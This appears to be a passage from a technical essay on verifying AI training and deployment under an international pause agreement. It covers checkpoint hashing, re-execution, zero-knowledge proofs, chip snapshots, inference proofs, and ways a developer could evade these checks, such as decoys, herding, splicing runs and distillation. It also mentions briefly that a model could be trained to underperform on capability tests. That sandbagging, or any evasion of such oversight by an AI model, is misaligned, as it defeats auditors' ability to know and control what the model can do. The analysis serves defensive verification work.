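Liu and Sharma avoid the storage problem by repeating some steps during training. After recording each step, their program chooses at random whether to repeat it, and it repeats about 1 percent of steps. The developer commits to each result before that choice, so it can't cheat only on the steps that the program won't repeat.

Recording all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the program records a *sketch*, made by multiplying the weights by fixed sets of random numbers and adding the results. Suppose a row of the model has two weights, 0.50 and 0.20, and the random numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.46. Changing either weight alone changes the sketch, so to hide a change, a cheat has to alter both, for example to 0.58 and 0.14, which also give 0.46.

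With more sets of random numbers, a cheat has to alter more weights. With 20 sets, it must change at least 21 in any row it touches. This makes the cheat easier to catch, because the program also compares one random weight whenever it repeats a step. In a test on a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma searched for changes that would alter the model's behaviour without affecting the sketch, and the sketch still exposed every meaningful change they found.

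The researchers also tried swapping, adding and removing training data. The system caught nearly every change that earlier research suggests is large enough to poison a model. But the researchers spread the false data evenly over the run. If a developer concentrates it in a few steps, the program has only a 1 percent chance of repeating each one. With ten false steps, the developer's chance of escaping detection is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent only at 299 false steps.

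The system slowed the training of their largest model by up to 19 percent and used up to 11 percent more memory. The verifier reads the finished record on an ordinary processor, without GPUs.

This efficiency depends on trusting a program that runs on the suspected developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer can't alter, copy or imitate it. That may be reasonable for their leaderboard of research models. A company or government with full control of the machines and a secret worth billions would have much more reason to break the program and far greater means to do so. Their mathematical proofs assume a stronger version in which the program also produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, but Liu and Sharma dropped that proof for speed.

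The verifier must also issue a single-use number for each run and treat an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise the developer could keep restarting until the random checks missed its false steps. The verifier also needs the weights and optimizer state from the start of the run. For a new model these are just random numbers, but a developer that continues training a secret model would have to give the verifier that model.

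### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-execution requires the developer to put its weights, data and code where somebody else can use them. Rival states may refuse to do this even in a data centre that both helped to build.

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove how it trained a model. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing proofs of training show that the final model came from a committed dataset and a random seed through the stated series of steps, without revealing the model or the data to the verifier. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier does usually learn the training procedure, which is often a trade secret,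 because the program that checks the proof contains it.

To make a proof, the developer writes the computation as an enormous set of equations and shows that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) review proving times in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

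Another kind of proof takes less computation and shows that a committed checkpoint achieves a claimed result on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation required doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but the proof doesn't show how the developer made the checkpoint.

Most proof systems for large models also use elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right that curves of about 256 bits are no longer safe, some of these proofs may be open to forgery. Systems built on hash functions avoid this problem.

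Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could work for frontier models if the verifier asked for proofs of only a random sample of the computation, and they propose a four-step design for doing this.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The procedure itself stays private.
2. During training, the developer's GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain.
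3. Devices on the cables between the developer's machines hash the data that pass through. All the other hashes come from the developer, which could otherwise invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place.
4. The verifier picks a step and some random positions in its results. The developer runs the step again and proves that the numbers in those positions follow from the inputs it committed to.

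The sampling works the same way as choosing segments. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 picks miss them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. The design also checks the rounded arithmetic that GPUs perform. Earlier systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly to make the training repeatable. That excludes the cost of producing the proofs. They estimate that proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so the verifier could ask for only a few of these proofs, along with many smaller ones.

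None of this system exists yet. In June 2026, its designers expected a working prototype to take about three years and listed thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to change each weight, for a full language model in ordinary GPU arithmetic. If that proves impossible, they would have to redesign the system. The design also covers only the first phase of training, and doesn't yet include reinforcement learning. Nor does it yet cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use a different part of the network for each word and include many of the largest models.

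*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, tentatively favors re-execution on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature. Under either plan, the verifier would randomly sample records that the developer had committed to beforehand.

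## How often must a developer commit?

How often a developer should publish a hash depends on what the hashes are for. One well-timed entry can date a finished model, but a verifier needs entries from throughout the run to check how the model was trained. During a pause, entries are useful even when the developer has nothing new to log.

In each case it helps to know how much training fits between two log entries. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, and training uses 40 percent of that capacity. The cluster then does 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A newer cluster might have 500,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast, and would do 12.5 times as much.

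| Interval | FLOP on 100,000 chips | FLOP on 500,000 newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Week | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^27 |

Shavit puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The older cluster could do that in a little over two hours, and the newer one in about ten minutes. An agreement should therefore limit the FLOP between entries rather than the hours, because a limit in hours would allow more training between entries every time developers buy better chips.

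### Dating a model to before or after a pause

In the dispute over 1 March, only the last entry before the deadline matters. If an unlogged model counts as newer than the deadline, long gaps between entries hurt the developer, not the verifier. A developer whose last weekly entry came six days before the deadline can't show that the training it did in those six days happened before the deadline. On the older cluster, that is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

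A developer that knows the deadline can log one more checkpoint shortly before it, allowing for the log's delay. Regular entries matter when the deadline comes as a surprise. For example, governments might agree on a pause after an accident and set the deadline a few days in the past so that nobody can rush to finish a model. A developer with daily entries would then lose credit for at most a day of training.

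For this purpose, a developer gains nothing by logging entries more often than the log can date them. If witnesses sign one tree head a day, 24 hourly entries all get the same date.

### Limiting the time to invent a history

A developer could instead commit once, at the end of the run. *OVIG* does this with a single Merkle root over all the saved states. This suits a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model, because the customer has already fixed the data, settings and seed, which leaves the company little to fabricate. A developer training its own model has much more freedom. If it commits only after 90 days, it can look at the finished model first and then spend as long as it likes constructing a false training history for it.

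If a developer has to log entries during the run, it must publish the early part of any false history before it knows what weights the real training will produce. Shavit makes a similar argument for committing to the data and settings at the start, because the developer can't prepare a false transcript leading to particular weights if those weights don't exist yet. Each later entry adds a constraint, because an invented segment has to connect two published checkpoints.

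*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists time limits among the ways to make false records harder to construct. For example, a developer that takes a beacon value at the start of every hour and logs a checkpoint at the end has at most an hour to forge each segment. The older cluster can perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in an hour, compared with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a forger who has the whole 90 days.

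The forger may have much less than this, since its chips must also do the training it declares. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who can account for all of a developer's large-scale computing limits how much is left for forgery. They suggest that verifiable delay functions might help too. These calculations take a set time no matter how many computers someone uses, but their results are quick to check.

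Shorter intervals between commits make forgery harder. Nobody knows how much computing a convincing false segment requires, so nobody can calculate how short the interval must be to make forgery impossible.

### Keeping segments short enough to re-execute

Re-execution gives a firmer answer because the verifier's hardware limits how much training it can repeat. If the developer trains on 100,000 chips and the trusted cluster has 1,000 of the same type, the cluster needs 100 hours to repeat one hour of training. The table applies this ratio to a 90-day run with 29 checks, which give the verifier a 95 percent chance of catching a record that is one-tenth invented.

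| Interval | Segments in the run | Share of the run repeated | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90 | 32 percent | 7.9 years |
| Hour | 2,160 | 1.3 percent | 121 days |
| Ten minutes | 12,960 | 0.2 percent | 20 days |
| One minute | 129,600 | 0.02 percent | 2 days |

Daily checkpoints are too infrequent for a verifier of this size. Hourly checkpoints are workable if the verifier can wait four months, but it probably can't in a dispute about a pause.

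Longer segments also weaken the comparison, because rounding differences build up and the verifier has to allow a larger error. *OVIG* tested this with an attacker that altered each training update as much as the check would tolerate, trying to change answers about which the model was nearly undecided. When the verifier compared a language model's weights, the attack never succeeded with segments of one step, but it succeeded in 13 percent of cases with 100 steps, 31 percent with 400 and every case with 2,000. For an image classifier, it succeeded 60 percent of the time even with one step. *OVIG*'s own check, which compares gradients at the end of the segment, blocked the attack at every length up to 2,000 steps. The tests involved fine-tuning and fairly small models, so they don't establish a safe length for a frontier run.

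Very short segments increase the computing time needed for checking. *OVIG* estimates this time for a million-step run in which a committee of five repeats 5 percent of the segments. The checks add 14 percent to the computing time with 2,000-step segments, but with one-step segments the total is 16 times that of the unchecked run, because the committee has to load far more checkpoints and verify far more Merkle proofs.

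Short segments also make random checks less likely to find a single false one. Twenty-nine random checks have a 32 percent chance of including one particular day of the 90, but only a 1.3 percent chance of including one particular hour. To catch spliced runs, Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment. Short segments help if the test measures how far the weights moved, because a jump from one run to another stands out more against an hour of normal training than against a day.

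### Intervals in published work

A developer doesn't have to publish a hash each time it saves a checkpoint. The published designs differ in both respects.

| Design | How often it records the model's state | When it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Every 1,000 steps | The developer hands over the record after training |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Every 50 steps | After each pass through the data |
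| *OVIG* | Every 1 to 2,000 steps | Once, after training |
| Liu and Sharma | Every step, as a short sketch | Every step |
| Shavit | At random, on average every ten days per chip | When the chip takes the snapshot |

These step counts don't transfer directly to large models. If a step of a frontier run takes ten seconds, 50 steps take about eight minutes and 1,000 take nearly three hours. By a common rule of thumb (six FLOP per weight for each word fragment in the training text), a 1,000-step segment in Choi and colleagues' experiment took about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which the older cluster would finish in a hundredth of a second.

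The type of check can also set a minimum frequency. Choi and colleagues need at least two checkpoints per pass through the data, because their test of the data order can only identify the segment an item belonged to. For a model trained in a single pass, two checkpoints in the whole run would be enough for that test but useless for re-execution.

### What the checkpoints cost to store

Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each takes up 14 bytes in a checkpoint: two for the weight itself, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A checkpoint is then 14 terabytes. Over 90 days, hourly checkpoints take up about 30 petabytes and daily ones about 1.3 petabytes.

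A developer could afford to store thirty petabytes. Baker and colleagues use prices of $90 for a two-terabyte drive and $2 for an hour on an AI chip. At those prices, the drives would cost $1.4 million, and 90 days on 100,000 chips would cost $432 million. Servers and backup copies could multiply the storage cost several times, but it would still be a small part of the total.

Interruptions to training may cost more. If training stops for one minute every hour to save a checkpoint, the developer loses 1.7 percent of its computing time, worth about $7 million. With ten-minute segments, the same pause would take 10 percent. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one, so a developer that wants segments that short needs a way to save checkpoints while training continues.

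A developer can also delete most of what it saves if the verifier picks segments to check after each pass through the data, as in Nguyen and colleagues' design. For a network with about 300,000 weights, this cut peak storage from 2,312 megabytes to 140. The reduction was smallest for the image classifier, at a factor of about 5. Its run had only 83 segments, so the ten that the trainer had to keep made up a large share.

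Large language models may be trained on most of their data only once, so a developer would do this daily instead. Each evening, it could publish one root for 24 hourly checkpoints, use a beacon to choose which segments to keep, and delete the rest. Even with 29 chosen segments, each with a checkpoint at both ends, it would store at most about 82 checkpoints, or 1.1 petabytes, at any time. As before, no draw may reveal anything about later draws.

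If training is exactly repeatable, the developer can hash a checkpoint every hour but keep only one file a day. If a verifier asks about the 3 p.m. checkpoint, the developer retrains from that day's saved file and shows that the result matches the 3 p.m. hash. This cuts storage 24-fold, and the verifier can still check any hour. Under the other scheme, a verifier can't check segments the developer has deleted, even if a whistleblower later gives it a reason to. Storage is cheap, so I expect a verifier to insist that the developer keep the files until the dispute period ends.

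### Reinforcement learning and branching runs

A developer can't commit in advance to the data that reinforcement learning will generate, and Shavit sees no obvious way around this. The verifier therefore has to rely more on time limits, which is a reason to add log entries more often.

Baker and colleagues suggest making a model's outputs depend on a value from the verifier, for instance through the seed for its random choices. A developer could apply this to each round of training:

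1. It logs the current checkpoint.
2. It takes a beacon value as the seed and has the model attempt a set of tasks.
3. It logs a hash of the attempts and their scores before training on them.

A verifier could then regenerate some of the attempts from the logged checkpoint and compare them, if the model's outputs are repeatable. The natural interval between commitments is one round of attempts, however long that takes. Generating attempts requires only the weights, at two bytes each, so the files for this check are 2 terabytes instead of 14. With a round every ten minutes, a month of these files would still take up 8.6 petabytes. The verifier would also need to check that the developer hadn't designed the tasks or scores to steer the model towards weights chosen beforehand, and there is no established test for that.

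Training branches when developers return to an earlier checkpoint because something went wrong, or train several specialised models from the same base. If every branch needs an hourly entry, 200 small experiments produce 200 entries an hour, most of them for trivial amounts of training. It makes more sense to require an entry for every 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The main run on 100,000 chips would then need an entry every hour and a branch on 1,000 chips every 100 hours, and the verifier would need the same amount of computation to repeat each segment.

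Each branch's compute total should include the compute its parent run had used before the split. Shavit warns that a developer could report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. If a branch leaves the main run at 10^25 FLOP and trains for another 2 × 10^24, its log should then show a total of 1.2 × 10^25.

### Why snapshots should come at random times

So far the developer has chosen which file to hash. In Shavit's design, the chips' built-in software takes snapshots of the weights in memory, and their timing is crucial. If the snapshots came every hour, on the hour, a developer doing forbidden training could load harmless weights at 9:59 and switch back at 10:01, losing only about 3 percent of its computing time. If they came at random, the developer would have to keep the harmless weights loaded all the time and could not do the forbidden training.

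Random timing helps only if the developer can't control or delay the snapshot. If a randomness beacon signalled that the developer had five minutes to log its current weights, the developer could use that time to load different ones. Shavit raises the same objection to having a central server tell the chips when to take snapshots, since the developer could swap the weights before passing on the signal.

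In the design, the software has a tiny chance of interrupting the chip to take a snapshot at every tick of the chip's clock. If it takes *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes none in *t* days is e^(−*ft*). At 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance of none in 30 days is e^(−3), or 5 percent, so a chip has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. Shavit calculates how many they need:

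s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × Tₘ/T, with q = [H/(aTC)] × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)).

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of catching a forbidden run.
- q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it.
- H is the size of run, in FLOP, above which the rules apply.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
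- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, which is a share H/(aTC) of the developer's total. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips does a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, this takes about 3,820 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total. Multiplying by 95 percent gives a *q* of 3.6 percent, so inspectors need to examine 63 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of finding a snapshot. Snapshots from before the run passes H aren't evidence of a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach 2H.

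Shavit gives the number of inspections per year for runs of different sizes, keeping the snapshot rate and detection probability constant. Chinchilla and PaLM are language models Google researchers published in 2022. The last three rows are projections.

| Run | FLOP | Developer owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
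| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.3 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | too few chips | too few chips | 58 |

The table appears to use an approximation that overstates the number of inspections when a run needs a large share of the chips. For a 30-day PaLM run on 1,000 chips, the formula gives about ten inspections a year, not the table's 29. Large runs are still much easier to catch than small ones. Shavit estimates that spreading a run over more time and fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because inspectors get more chances to find it.

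The formula also shows how often the chips need to take snapshots. The example with 63 inspections a month assumes one snapshot every ten days. Taking one a day would reduce the number of inspections only to 60, while taking one every hundred days would raise it to 232. One every ten days is therefore a sensible choice for monthly inspections.

More frequent snapshots could also slow training considerably. With 100,000 chips and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, some chip takes a snapshot every 8.6 seconds on average. If the whole cluster waits a tenth of a second each time, it loses 1.2 percent of its computing time, or about 12 percent if it waits a full second.

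Developers still need to log their own checkpoints when chips take snapshots, because the verifier re-runs training from the last logged checkpoint before the snapshot. If the developer logs hourly, the verifier repeats less than an hour of training.

### Regular entries during a pause

A developer that logs only when it trains has nothing to log during a pause. Outsiders then can't tell whether it is keeping the agreement, has abandoned it or has a broken server. Scheduled entries reduce this doubt.

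Each entry could contain the hash of the previous entry, the hash of the last checkpoint from before the pause, and a signed statement that the developer has not trained since. It should also include a recent beacon value. Otherwise the developer could sign a year's worth of entries on the first day and post them automatically.

The right frequency depends on how quickly the other parties can respond. Suppose entries are due weekly and inspectors arrive within a week of a missed one. A developer that starts training just after posting an entry has up to 14 days before anyone arrives. In that time it could do 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP on the older cluster or 6 × 10^26 on the newer one, and the second figure is about twice what the older cluster does in 90 days. Daily entries would shorten the 14 days to eight. Hourly entries would remove less than one more day, so once entries are daily, the parties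 would gain more by speeding up inspections.

Posting more often also causes more false alarms. If one submission in a thousand fails by accident, a developer that posts hourly for 90 days will miss about two entries, while one that posts daily has about a 9 percent chance of missing even one. For most agreements, daily entries to two logs would be a reasonable compromise.

A developer that trains in secret can still post its daily statement on time, but it then leaves a series of signed, dated false statements. If an employee or inspector later found the training, these would make the deception hard to explain away.

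## How could a developer commit to decoy checkpoints, and what would limit it?

A developer that expects questions can log decoy checkpoints months in advance. A decoy checkpoint is a file logged on time and with a correct hash, which the developer plans to misrepresent later. Readers can't identify a decoy from the log alone, because an entry fixes a file's contents without showing its purpose.

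The file has to exist when the developer logs its hash, so a model finished in April can't match a February entry. Even if the developer logged a billion random strings in February, the chance that the April file's hash would match one of them would be less than 1 in 10^68.

This protection covers only entries that include a hash of the weights. If training is exactly repeatable, the code, data and seed determine the final weights before anyone has computed them. A developer could log those three in February, train the model in April, and argue that it had in a sense existed since February. The parties should presumably rule this out by agreeing that the code, data and seed don't count as a model.

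### The herding attack

John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno described a theoretical exception in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (2006). A fraudster publishes a hash, says it is the hash of a prediction, waits for the event, and then produces a document that describes the event correctly and has the published hash.

The attack exploits how functions such as SHA-256 read a file. SHA-256 reads the file in 64-byte blocks and updates a 256-bit running value after each one. The value after the last block is the hash. The fraudster first picks 2^k different running values and pairs them off. For each pair, it searches for two blocks, one for each value, that lead to the same result. It then pairs off the results and repeats the search, as in a knockout tournament, until one value is left, and publishes the hash that follows from it.

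After the event, the fraudster writes the document and tries different filler at the end until the running value matches one of the 2^k starting values. The fraudster already knows which blocks lead from that value to the published hash. For a checkpoint, the document would be the April model, and the extra blocks would take up about six kilobytes, which is easy to hide in a file of several terabytes.

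A larger *k* makes the preparation harder and the final search easier. For a 256-bit hash, the preparation takes about 2^(130 + k/2) computations and the search about 2^(256 − k). The two are equal when *k* is 84, at about 2^172 each. The Bitcoin network, at very roughly 10^21 hashes a second, would need more than 10^23 years for each step. SHA-3 has a larger internal state, so herding it is no easier than guessing, and a developer that also has to log a SHA-3 hash gains nothing from the attack.

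Herding takes much less computation once collisions are easy to find. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger announced that they had predicted the winner of the next US presidential election, and published an MD5 hash as proof. They had made twelve PDF files with that hash, each naming a different winner. But they had to write all twelve files before they published the hash. A developer that wants a choice of twelve models can log a separate hash for each, without breaking the hash function.

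### Logging many files and opening one

Suppose the developer logs a strong model and a weak one in February. In June it releases the strong model and opens that model's entry to prove that the model is older than the pause. If the other parties had instead asked how advanced its best model was on 1 March, it would have opened the weak model's entry, and that opening would have been valid too.

A developer could also log two data lists for one set of weights, one with forbidden sources and one without, and reveal only the clean list when asked. Choi and colleagues require a training protocol to have "uniqueness", which means that the developer can't find a second dataset that would produce the same weights if training were done honestly, even with plenty of time. They propose deriving the random seed from the data for this purpose.

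No such mathematical trick prevents a developer from choosing among several real models. The natural remedy is to require the developer to describe each file when logging it and to account for every entry later. The entry could include a salted label such as "run 7, final checkpoint, our most capable model so far". In a dispute, the developer gives a trusted checker a full, labelled list of its entries up to the deadline, and the checker compares the list with the log. If the agreement counts unexplained entries against the developer, the developer can't quietly ignore the ones that don't suit it.

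A checker has to open the files because their labels can be false. Opening all of them may be impractical, since a frontier run can produce thousands of checkpoints of 14 terabytes each. The checker can open a random sample, chosen with a beacon value published only after the list is final. If 5 percent of the entries are false, a checker who opens 58 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 0.05.

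That calculation assumes a very long log. In a log of 200 entries, the checker's odds of finding at least one false entry are slightly better if ten are false, because the checker never draws the same entry twice, but much worse if only one or two are false.

| False entries among 200 | Chance that 58 openings find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 82 percent |
| 10 | 97 percent |

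The checker would have to open 190 of the 200 entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single decoy. A developer needs only one decoy to misrepresent its best model, so random openings are a poor defence against this lie, which is the one that matters most in a pause. They work better against a developer that fills its log with junk entries to give itself more options later.

The checker can improve its odds by always opening the last entry of each run, the last entries before the deadline and anything labelled as the developer's best model, and sampling at random only from the rest. It can also spread the openings over time, because entries can't change and the checker never needs to open one twice to establish what it is. Five new openings a week would cover 200 entries in 40 weeks, but covering the 2,160 hourly entries of a 90-day run would take more than eight years.

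These figures also assume that the checker recognises any decoy it examines, which is easy if the decoy is a file of random numbers but not if it is a genuine model with a misleading label.

### A weaker model in place of the best one

A pause agreement might require each developer to freeze its most capable model and log it, so that the others have a baseline. A developer could log a weaker model as its most capable and keep improving the stronger one. The hash, date and signature would all be correct, and so would the training record, because the developer did train the weaker model.

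The checker can compare the frozen model with the developer's public product. If the product answers hard questions better, the frozen model was falsely labeled the developer's best. This suggests that a careful developer would choose a decoy at least as good as its public product, so the lie could hide only the gap between its best public model and its best private one. That gap can be important, since Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

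Capability tests can also be fooled, because a developer could present its real best model but train it to do badly on them. Choi and colleagues point out that developers can hide a model's capabilities from auditors who only ask it questions, and that an auditor who knows the training data can target its tests better. For example, if the data included a large collection of software exploits but the model seems unable to write one, the auditor can test that ability further.

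Evidence from outside the log can also expose a decoy. In Shavit's design, a chip used to train the real model would probably hold a snapshot of it, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that matches the snapshot.

### Proving which model is in service

A developer could also pass the inspection with one model and serve another to its customers. For example, if the agreement allows it to sell only the frozen model, it could switch its service to a better model in April and keep the old name.

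FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from several universities and companies, could help expose a decoy checkpoint. The developer first makes a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so that each calculation has exactly one correct result, and publishes a commitment to those weights. Each proof then shows that the committed model gave a particular answer.

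The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec reports that making the commitment took about 39 minutes, and that one H100 chip could then prove about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was nearly 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

Proving every answer would multiply the developer's computing bill many times, but a verifier can check a sample instead. A thousand requests of 1,024 tokens would take one chip about 2.6 hours, or roughly $5 at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume. The developer must have sent its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, or it could use the approved model for those alone.

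The limited coverage of each proof is a bigger problem than the cost. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, reports that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one that the model ranks as most likely to come next, and not the random choice among likely tokens that chatbots normally make. The whole-number version also doesn't exactly match the original model. On two sets of text, its top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions.

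An honest developer that serves the 16-bit model would therefore fail about 14 to 19 of 200 checks, even if the service always chose the top token. If an unrelated model disagreed at 25 percent of positions, it would fail about 50, and the verifier could easily tell the difference. But a developer that cheats during a pause is likely to serve a version of the frozen model trained for a few more weeks, which might agree with the original nearly all the time. The verifier could then be unable to distinguish its extra failures from those caused by rounding. Nobody seems to have measured this, though it would be useful to do so.

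Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to any proof about a whole-number substitute because the substitute isn't the model that runs. Song's system leaves the service as it is and checks random pieces of the real calculation, allowing for rounding errors. The guarantee is looser. At the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. Tightening the threshold from the default 50 percent to 10 percent raises the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073.

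Solberg instead asks the developer to serve the whole-number model itself. A proof then covers the whole reply, including the random choices, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. Customers get a slightly different model, whose top choice matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights, so at present the system suits public models.

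Methods that take less computation give weaker evidence or need more access. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation in a Merkle tree and opens only randomly chosen paths through it. The paper tests this on models of up to 7 billion weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues for reproducing answers exactly, because a checker that accepts near matches leaves room for hidden work, such as unreported requests that the provider adds to a batch.

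The verifier also has to connect any such proof to the log. FlashProve's commitment covers the converted weights and is not the SHA-256 hash of a checkpoint. The developer would presumably have to log both the commitment and the hash before the pause, and let a trusted checker with the original file confirm that the conversion started from it. Sable makes this step easier because a fixed program converts the original model, and the commitment is an ordinary Merkle root that anyone with the file can recompute.

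FlashProve is also still a prototype. Its designers proved the protocol sound in the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

Even a perfect proof would apply only to answers that the developer gives to outsiders. Song writes that the statement being proved is about having a correct record of the calculation, "not about which GPU executed what". A developer could serve the weak model to the public, prove every answer, and use a stronger one in-house. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic's suggested uses include letting regulators confirm that hardware is running models and not training them. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) cautions against relying mainly on this approach and notes that it also needs measures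 to account for undeclared computation.

### Logging one run and presenting another's model

A developer could carry out and carefully log a proper training run, then present a model from a different run as its result. The verifier would re-execute segments of the proper run and find nothing wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol permits this, because it doesn't require the logged segments to form one continuous run ending at the submitted model. They suggest a fix that takes almost no computation. The verifier checks that each segment's final weights have the same hash as the next segment's starting weights, and that the last hash belongs to the submitted model. For example, if segment 41 ends with weights whose hash begins 5c and segment 42 starts with weights whose hash begins e7, the record combines two runs.

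In their design, the record of a segment's start includes the optimizer state, but the record of its end includes only the weights. This suggests that a forger could swap the optimizer state wherever two segments meet, unless the protocol also requires a hash of that state at the end of each segment.

Matching hashes still don't prove that training produced each checkpoint from the one before it. The developer could log a proper run up to segment 5,000, record the other run's model as the end of segment 5,001, and continue from there. Every hash would match, and only that one segment would be false. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that their ten random checks would find a single altered segment only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time, even in their short runs.

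A jump between two runs moves the weights a long way, and the verifier can plot how far they move in every segment, as Choi and colleagues do. Suppose the distance between the two models equals the movement in 100 normal segments. A single segment covering that distance would stand out on the plot, so the developer would have to spread the jump over at least 100 false segments to make it look normal. In a run of 10,000 segments, 100 false ones are 1 percent of the record. Checking 299 segments at random would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them, while checking 29 would give only a 25 percent chance.

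This trade-off is an inference from the two methods, and no experiment has tested them together against such a forger. The trade-off also depends on the two models being far apart. If the second run branched off from the first a day earlier, the jump might be no larger than the change over a few normal segments.

The chain also has to continue past main training, or the developer can attribute any difference between the last checkpoint and the released model to finishing work. Each later step, such as converting the weights to a compact format or averaging several versions, should have its own entry that lists every checkpoint used. Conversion and averaging are quick, so the checker can repeat them and compare hashes.

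### Old models presented as new

A developer may also want to make an old model look new. Suppose an agreement allows training runs during the pause up to some limit on computation. The developer has a strong model from February that it never logged. In June it logs and releases that model as the product of a permitted run. The chips that were supposedly training it were free for something else.

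A timestamp can't expose this, but the agreement can require a training record in which a fresh beacon value sets the data order for each segment. If the beacon also determines the initial random weights, a genuine run must have started after the first value was published. A developer with an old model would have to invent a training path from the new random weights to the old model's weights, and re-running randomly chosen segments would probably expose it.

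The rule is much weaker when the agreement lets developers start from an existing model. The developer can then declare a mediocre logged model as the start, though it would still have to invent the training steps between that model and the strong hidden one. If it instead logs the strong model as the start and claims only the few steps that followed, the record is accurate and the deception fails. The verifier must reject any run whose starting checkpoint has no log entry and no history.

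A subtler method, distillation, passes all of these checks. The developer can have the hidden model write a large amount of text and then train a new model on it. The new run is a real training run that starts from fresh random weights, uses the beacon values and re-executes perfectly. But much of the new model's ability comes from the hidden model, and so from computation that the record doesn't include.

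The data list would include the text but might not show who wrote it. An agreement could require developers to label machine-written data and use it only if it came from a logged model. A verifier could then pick a random sample of that data and ask for proof that a logged model wrote it, either by regenerating the text or with something like FlashProve. No published scheme for checkpoint logs appears to include such a rule. Even with one, a developer could claim that people wrote the text or that it came from the web.

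When a pause begins, the parties could ask each developer to list its finished models by 1 March, with their hashes and test scores, and state which of them it may release later. A developer could then release an old model in June without pretending that it was new. Developers would still be tempted to finish as many models as possible in February, but the list would show the others how many there were, unless the developer left some out.

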